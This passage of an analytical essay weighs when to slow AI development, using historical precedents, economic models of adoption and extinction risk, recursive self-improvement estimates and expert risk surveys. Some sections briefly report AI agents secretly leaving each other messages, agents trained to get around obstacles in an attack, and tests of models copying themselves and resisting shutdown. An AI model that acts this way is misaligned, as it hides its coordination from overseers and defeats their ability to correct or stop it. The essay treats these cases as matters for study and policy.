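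The makers of these products also differed in what they knew. The harm from CFCs surprised everyone, although manufacturers disputed the science for years after 1974. The makers of leaded petrol knew from the start that lead was a poison. For decades the industry paid for most of the research, and its chief medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, insisted that lead should stay until somebody proved it was harming the public. Thalidomide's maker falls between the two. It didn't foresee the birth defects, but it played down the reports of nerve damage it had been receiving since 1959.

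More research would have helped with CFCs, but it would have helped much less with lead, because the companies that stood to lose from the findings controlled the research. AI developers don't fit either pattern neatly, since some of them warn publicly about catastrophe while selling the product. For a particular fault, though, it still matters whether the company is unaware of it or is playing it down. OpenAI's leaders apparently didn't know in early July that agents had been leaving each other messages, so better communication would have helped. If a company knew about such a fault and played it down, only outsiders with access to the evidence could correct it.

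### Alarms that came to nothing

Some feared dangers never appear. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes between organisms, and several worried that a modified microbe might escape and cause an epidemic. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as the experiments proved safe. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

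This alarm did little harm to research. It delayed some experiments by months and a few by years, and the rules were loosened as the evidence came in. The episode is a good precedent for reversible precautions, but the biologists had a much easier task than AI developers do. Few laboratories could do the work, little money depended on it yet, and the experiments didn't become several times more powerful each year.

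Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They concluded that only four were false alarms, including the American swine flu scare of 1976 and the fear that saccharin caused cancer in people. In the other cases, the risk was real, scientists hadn't settled the question, or governments had never acted on the alarm.

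Hansen and Tickner started from 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms, so their result shows mainly that people use the label carelessly. It doesn't show that 84 out of 88 alarms in general are true. Estimating that share would require a list of all the warnings scientists have given about new technologies, including forgotten ones, and nobody has such a list.

The lists of ignored warnings have the opposite bias. The first volume of *Late lessons*, published in 2001, examined hazards to workers, the public and the environment, and whether people could have acted in time to prevent harm. Such a list includes asbestos but leaves out hundreds of products that people once worried about and that turned out to be fine. There could be enough correct warnings to fill two volumes even if only 5% of all early warnings were right.

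Successful precautions also make it hard to tell which alarms were false. If the containment rules after Asilomar had prevented an outbreak, the danger would look just as imaginary today. The historical record also includes only catastrophes that people survived, so we can't use it to estimate how often a technology destroys the society that would have recorded the event. Past cases are better evidence of how long it takes to discover and fix mistakes than of how likely the next alarm is to be true.

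### What waiting can teach

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how long people should wait when they don't know whether a warning about a new technology is false. In their model, the economy can switch to the technology one sector at a time.

- The new technology improves faster than the old one, so its advantage grows.
- It may have a hidden flaw that will cause a disaster. People start with a belief µ₀ about the chance of this. If there is a flaw, the disaster strikes at a random time, at a rate of λ a year.
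- After a disaster, every sector still using the new technology suffers damage each year, in proportion to how capable the technology is.
- A sector that tries to switch back is stuck with the new technology with probability η.

Every quiet year makes the flaw less likely. After t years without a disaster, the chance that there is a flaw has fallen to

µ = µ₀e^(−λt) / (µ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − µ₀).

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the initial chance of a flaw (µ₀) is 20%. If there is a flaw, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, so the yearly rate (λ) is 0.05. The chance of a flaw falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

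A sector should switch once

gain this year > µ × λ × η × L,

where L is the total future loss to a sector that gets stuck. The right-hand side multiplies the chance that there is a flaw, the chance that it strikes this year if it exists, the chance of getting stuck, and the cost of being stuck. If sectors could always switch back, η would be zero and each could adopt the technology as soon as it was better. Irreversible damage is what makes waiting worthwhile.

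Private firms adopt the technology too fast because they count only the part of L, the damage from a disaster, that falls on them. The model gives the waiting times below for a sector where a disaster would do damage worth three times the sector's output. The firm bears damage worth about 1.7 times that output and other people bear the rest, a split that follows the pattern in Acemoglu and Lensman's own example.

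| Yearly improvement in the new technology | Best wait for society | Wait the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 35 years | 27 years |
| 3.8% | 48 years | 33 years |

The result is that society should wait longer for the technology that improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and a few years' delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In this example, faster improvement also widens the gap between how long it is best for the firm to wait and how long it is best for everyone that it waits, from 8 years to 15.

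A tax on using the technology could close that gap if the government set it separately for each sector. A single rate would often fail because it can't change which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Governments could instead ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looked small, and let other sectors use it.

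### The assumptions behind the wait

The 35-year figure should not be read as advice about AI. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution, and those conclusions depend heavily on several assumptions.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that people learn the same amount by waiting, however little they use the technology. A disaster becomes visible on the same schedule whether one sector has adopted the technology or all of them have. With thalidomide, however, Americans could learn by waiting only because Europeans were taking the drug. If nobody had used it, nobody would have learned anything, which is close to OpenAI's argument for releasing models in small steps. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might help people learn to use the technology safely, or might add to the risk, but they leave both possibilities for later work.

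Other economists have studied learning by experiment. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) consider a regulator who first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or must go through supervised trials, then uses the trial results to approve or withdraw it. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) find that a fixed tax on risky research, combined with a hard limit on the amount of experimentation, holds up however a company learns about its technology. Trials and limits like these suit AI better than simply waiting, provided the trials themselves can't cause the disaster.

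The formula also assumes that the flaw is a fixed fact about the technology, so a decade without problems is evidence about every later decade. With AI, a year without problems from one model is much weaker evidence about the next model, which may be able to do things the first could not. People may therefore learn more slowly than the formula implies, which is a reason to wait longer, or to wait again at each new level of ability.

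The model also assumes that damage after a disaster would outweigh the technology's benefits in each sector. If the damage were small, faster improvement would be a reason to adopt sooner, and it could also be one if regulation prevented misuse. The model further assumes that the technology keeps improving even when nobody uses it. AI companies pay for much of their research with money from customers and investors, so slower adoption would probably slow the technology too. That would make waiting less attractive, though any damage would also come from a weaker system.

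### Growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks a blunter question: how much risk of extinction is faster economic growth worth? Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that AI raises incomes by g a year and carries a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. For Americans today v is about 6, because economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. Jones sets g at a spectacular 10%. The AI is then worth running today only if the yearly risk of extinction is below about 1.7%.

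As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. When v reaches g/δ, they should stop. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people.

| | Yearly risk of 1% | Yearly risk of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | Run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction | Don't start |
| γ = 2 | Run it for 4.5 years and accept 4% | Don't start |
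| γ = 3 | Run it for 2.4 years and accept 2% | Don't start |

At γ = 1, every doubling of income makes life better by the same amount, so becoming 55 times richer can justify a large risk of extinction. At γ = 2, the benefits of money level off. Even infinite wealth would make an average American's life only a sixth better than it is now, so they should not accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get it. Poorer people could reasonably accept more risk because they gain more from extra income.

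Jones finds that if AI also cuts death rates, much larger risks can be worth taking, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. Bostrom's case for an early launch depends on the same point.

Jones admits that his risks of 1% and 2% are made up. In his model, people know the risk exactly and never learn more about it, while in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, some people survive the disaster and can learn from it. With γ = 1 in Jones's model, the best plan switches from 40 years of rapid growth to none when the risk goes from 1% to 2%, and no expert can tell those two risks apart. Combining the models suggests that a society in that position should spend a great deal to find out which risk it faces before it commits itself, as long as it can find out without taking the gamble.

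### How late is too late for AI

AI leaves less time to correct mistakes. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 in the six months it might take to discover a fault. Over a delay of four years, as with thalidomide, it would grow by a factor of about 4,000 if the trend lasted that long.

A system's danger doesn't rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can handle. A delay in correcting a fault also matters only if newer systems share the fault. A new model may not repeat an older one's wrong answer about tax law, but it could have the same habit if the habit comes from the training method. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded the agents in the Hugging Face attack for getting around obstacles, and a more capable agent with that habit gets around more of them.

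Finding faults faster helps as much as slowing development does. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, a fault found after six months would be found after growth by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. Finding it after three months at the present pace would have the same effect. Even people who oppose any slowdown could accept this argument for monitoring and outside inspectors. The argument fails when a fault does its damage before anyone could notice, or when nobody can undo the damage.

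Developers can still withdraw most commercial models after release. The models run on computers that the developer controls or rents, and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can add a filter, restrict an account or switch the model off. Firms that had built their business on the model would suffer, and Collingridge would expect them to resist. Withdrawing a model will become harder as more hospitals, banks and ministries come to rely on particular systems.

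Publishing a model's weights is practically irreversible. Once thousands of people have downloaded the file, the developer can change the licence and ask websites to remove it, but law-abiding users are the most likely to comply, and the developer can't find or repair the other copies. Theft of the weights creates the same problem. In Acemoglu and Lensman's rule, η is close to 1 for an open model and might be 0.1 for one that its developer still hosts. If everything else were equal, the same suspected flaw would then count about ten times as heavily against publishing as against hosting.

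Releasing a model's weights openly makes its mistakes easier to find, but the model can't be recalled afterward. Independent researchers can examine the weights directly, repeat each other's experiments, and work without the developer's permission. With a closed model, they depend on whatever access the company allows. Finding the mistake probably matters more than recalling the model when the problem is bias in hiring decisions, since employers can stop using it, but recall matters far more when the model can help someone make biological weapons.

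A developer could get some of both by hosting a model for several months before publishing its weights. Months without incident would not be enough to show that the weights are safe to publish, because a hosted model has filters that anyone who downloads the weights can remove. The developer would meanwhile have to give outside testers a version without safeguards. The wait would also give society a little time to build the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

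### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If each model speeds up work on the next, developers have less time to find faults with every generation. A faulty model may also help write the tests its successor has to pass.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and they count tasks without measuring how much each one mattered. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' scores on a benchmark for reproducing research results rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. However, reproducing a result is easier than finding a new one, and neither measure shows whether better models arrive sooner.

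METR's study of Anthropic, which put the speed-up at 1.9 times, does address that, though Infobae reports that METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

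Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. After reading her colleagues' November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks they seem to have crossed it, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

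Cotra and Anthropic may disagree less than they seem to. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, as METR guesses, AI alone has brought the rate to about 1.7, and METR's margin of error extends well above and below 2. Anthropic also made its judgement two months before METR's investigation ended. A company can therefore be uncertain whether it has crossed a threshold like this at the time when the answer is supposed to trigger its precautions.

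AI could make two years' worth of progress in one year without the acceleration being self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Better models help researchers find more efficient training methods, and those methods produce better models. This loop sustains itself only if each gain in capability leads to another at least as large.

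Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that the feedback loop can sustain itself only if a one-point gain makes AI research at least 15% more productive. This is roughly because gaining another point requires methods about 15% more efficient, which a smaller boost to research would not produce. Based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, they estimate that the actual boost per point has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising.

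Feedback below the threshold still matters a great deal. At 9%, each point of progress leads to another 9/15, or 0.6, of a point, which leads to 0.36 of a point, and so on. In a simple version of the model, where outside inputs keep growing steadily, this eventually multiplies the pace of progress by

1 / (1 − r),

where r is the fraction of each gain that the loop returns.

| Extra research productivity per point | r | Eventual pace compared with no feedback |
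|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 12% | 0.8 | 5 times |
| 14% | 0.93 | 15 times |
| 15% or more | 1 or more | No steady pace, because progress keeps accelerating |

So METR's doubling is compatible with feedback that falls well short of sustaining itself. But the pace rises sharply near that threshold. Going from 9% to 12% would double the eventual speed of progress, though the change might look modest in a survey of engineers.

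In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration behind these numbers very loose and a first draft. Shortages could weaken the loop, for example if AI lacks good judgement about which ideas to pursue or there aren't enough computers to run experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work besides final training runs, so a million AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for a machine. Cunningham and Whitfill don't find the evidence for any such bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR saw no sign that major bottlenecks would arise at Anthropic over the next twelve months, though it isn't confident about that.

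Full automation could strengthen the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy will do that, but the result suggests how strong the loop becomes in such models once people are no longer needed. Anthropic still needs its researchers, who told METR that AI mainly assists them and that its fully independent contributions play a smaller part. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing signs that this will change soon.

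Experts also disagree about how much more productive staff must be to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that its staff would need roughly ten times the productivity boost it observed with Mythos, which it put at about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of fivefold. Anthropic's staff have since reported a twelvefold boost. If both figures were right, the pace should have more than doubled by now, so either the staff are exaggerating or something else is holding the work back. Forecasters have also underestimated the speed-up. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

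Collingridge's dilemma also applies to the self-improvement loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. The result is a number much like the reproduction number of a disease. Above 1, improvements grow from one generation of models to the next, and below 1 they fade. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, just as an outbreak can begin with a handful of cases. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1. A government might therefore act too late if it waits for visible acceleration, or act unnecessarily if it reacts to every year of fast progress.

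The remedy is to measure the feedback itself. Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could publish, including how quickly their training methods are becoming more efficient, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between people and computers. They found no public data on how much companies spend running AI models to do research. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defends the redactions in METR's report by arguing that an exact account of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason not to publish the details, but the company could still show them to a regulator.

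## How likely experts think a catastrophe is

In the earlier calculation, a year's delay was worthwhile at a 5% risk of extinction but not at a 0.1% risk. Experts' estimates span that range and extend beyond it in both directions. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

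### The main surveys

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its 2023 survey received answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

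The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. For example, five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would produce the same median (5%) and mean (about 16%). The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but someone who considers every researcher equally likely to be right should use the mean.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The doubling probably exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share who answer 10% or more passes half. That share was already 41% to 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in 2024.

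From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 forecasters went through four stages of prediction and debate, as Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute. Roughly half were experts on dangers such as AI and nuclear war, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers hoped that debate and cash prizes would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that this mostly didn't happen. The median expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

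The Forecasting Research Institute's newest estimates come from a panel it surveyed in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

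| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% |

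The panel's answers are the most direct expert judgement on whether speed raises the risk. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves less time for laws and society to adapt. However, the fivefold difference doesn't show how much a slowdown would help, because the two scenarios also differ in how capable AI is in 2030. Some experts may have thought that AI in the slow scenario wouldn't become dangerous enough to kill so many people this century.

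Superforecasters take the risk of an AI disaster seriously. In 2026 they gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with the experts' 62%. Their doubts in 2022 seem to have been about whether a disaster would go on to kill everyone.

People often miss these distinctions in public debate. On TVW, Aaron Scher of MIRI described the 10% in the AI Impacts survey as the chance that the technology "kills us all", though some respondents were thinking of permanent disempowerment. An MIT AI Risk Initiative study of more than 270 experts also produced a figure of 10%, for catastrophic harm within five years if there were no further safeguards. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody would count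 if the losses were large enough.

### What insiders say

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put it above 10% within the next decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he was giving a personal view and said the risk from today's models was low. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, who said about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

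These people are far from a random sample. Nanda and Irving gave their figures in the Palisade Research videos, whose makers found participants through their own contacts and admit that safety staff are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Insiders could overestimate the danger for several reasons. Many alignment researchers took the job because they were already worried, and they work with others who feel the same. They also spend their days on tests designed to bring out a model's worst behaviour. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also mentions the suspicion of regulatory capture. The employees in the videos say their fears are sincere, which is probably true but doesn't show that the fears are correct.

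Motivated reasoning and the departure of the most worried staff could instead make insiders' estimates too low. Nanda says he would quit if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. That belief is a good reason to stay, but wanting to stay also gives him an incentive to believe that his work can reduce the danger. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

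Insiders know things that outsiders don't, because they have used models that nobody else has seen. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts probably heard from too few of them, because frontier companies now publish less in the venues where it finds respondents. But this knowledge helps much more with predicting what AI will do next year than with judging how governments would react to an accident or whether an engineered virus would reach remote islands.

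### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute later tried to find out why such large disagreements persist. In 2023 it brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them argue for eight weeks. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

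The groups looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The next alarming test result is therefore unlikely to convince the sceptics.

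The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics expected change to come slowly, as it usually has, and thought people would have time to respond. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed, which is hard to settle by argument because each side relied on general beliefs about how the world changes as well as on facts about AI.

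### Whether the numbers mean anything

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting fires in similar houses, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that without such a record, or a well-tested theory like the one astronomers use to predict an asteroid's path, an estimate of extinction risk is only a guess expressed as a number. They concluded that governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates.

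A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't solve this. Suppose one forecaster thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% and another thinks it is 1%. The first would expect ten years without a catastrophe with 99% probability and the second with 90%, so ten such years would be little evidence of who was right. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims need to be falsifiable. Her objection is a fair criticism of the probability itself, but less fair to the argument behind it, because researchers can test some of its steps, such as whether training makes models resist shutdown.

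Wording can also change the answers. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. They gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI researchers' answers varied less. In 2023, the median answers to the three versions of the extinction question were 5%, 5% and 10%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's method against what its author considers misconceptions.

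But the version of the question with the 10% median asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people being unable to control AI. The 5% version covered every way AI might cause the same outcome, including loss of control. The outcome can't be more likely to result from one of those causes than from all of them combined. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that naming a particular danger makes it seem more likely.

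The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suspects that researchers who aren't worried about AI never opened the invitation. In 2024, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, but if only a fifth of those who didn't reply would have said the same, the share among everyone invited would be about 23%.

Self-selection can have large effects. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member chose 40–60% on nearly the same question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). An invitation sent to thousands of published researchers should attract a much less skewed group.

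Experts may also repeat each other. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and suggests that their answers probably echo published polls. A researcher with no firm view might also repeat the 10% they have seen in polls. If many do, a thousand answers contain far less information than a thousand independent judgements would.

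### Acting without a number

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid making an estimate, because whatever it does will be sensible only if the risk is within some range. Suppose a law would cost C a year and cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would do harm worth H. The law is worth having if the yearly chance p satisfies

p > 10C / H.

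This example values the harm from a catastrophe at $100 trillion, which is roughly a year of the world's output and far too low for human extinction. If a law to reduce the risk costs $10 billion a year, a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the law would lower the annual chance of catastrophe by less than 0.01 percentage points. Nobody can check that estimate unless the government states it.

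By the same calculation, a rough estimate is often enough to judge a policy. The concerned group's 20% is about 0.3% a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100, and the sceptics' 0.12% is about 0.0016%. The two groups would disagree about the $10 billion law, but if a law with the same effect cost $100 million, the threshold would be 0.001% and even the sceptics should support it. The dispute over probabilities therefore matters most for expensive measures, such as a long pause, and hardly at all for cheap ones, such as requiring companies to report incidents.

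Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this for measures that impose little burden, since they recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They object to using an unreliable estimate to justify drastic restrictions. That is reasonable, but they still have to assume that the risk isn't 50%, because a risk that high would easily justify drastic restrictions. Having to act on some number also gives a government no more reason to trust any particular estimate, such as 10%.

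### Whether forecasters have underestimated AI

AI has often improved faster than forecasters expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress outcomes that later occurred, and experts gave 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. This weakens the argument that superforecasters' general record makes them the better judges of AI, but doesn't refute it, because missing a few milestones that all depend on the same trend may amount to a single error.

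AI researchers have made similar mistakes. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of being able to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from one unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, though it warned that the others could contain errors. If mathematicians find that even a few belong in the top journals, the forecast was about two decades too late.

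If the 2026 panel is right that rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely, people who underestimate progress are likely to underestimate the risk too. For example, someone who accepts the panel's 2% and 10%, treats those scenarios as the only two, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the risk at 3.6%. If events convince her that the chance of rapid progress is 60%, her estimate should rise to 6.8%, nearly doubling. That change is still much smaller than the eightfold gap between the experts and superforecasters of 2022.

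Researchers have come to expect powerful AI sooner, but their estimates of the danger have hardly changed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%, and the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. Perhaps they thought that the danger depends on how hard alignment is and hardly at all on when powerful AI arrives. Many of them may also never have connected the two questions, in which case their risk estimates don't yet reflect the progress that surprised them.
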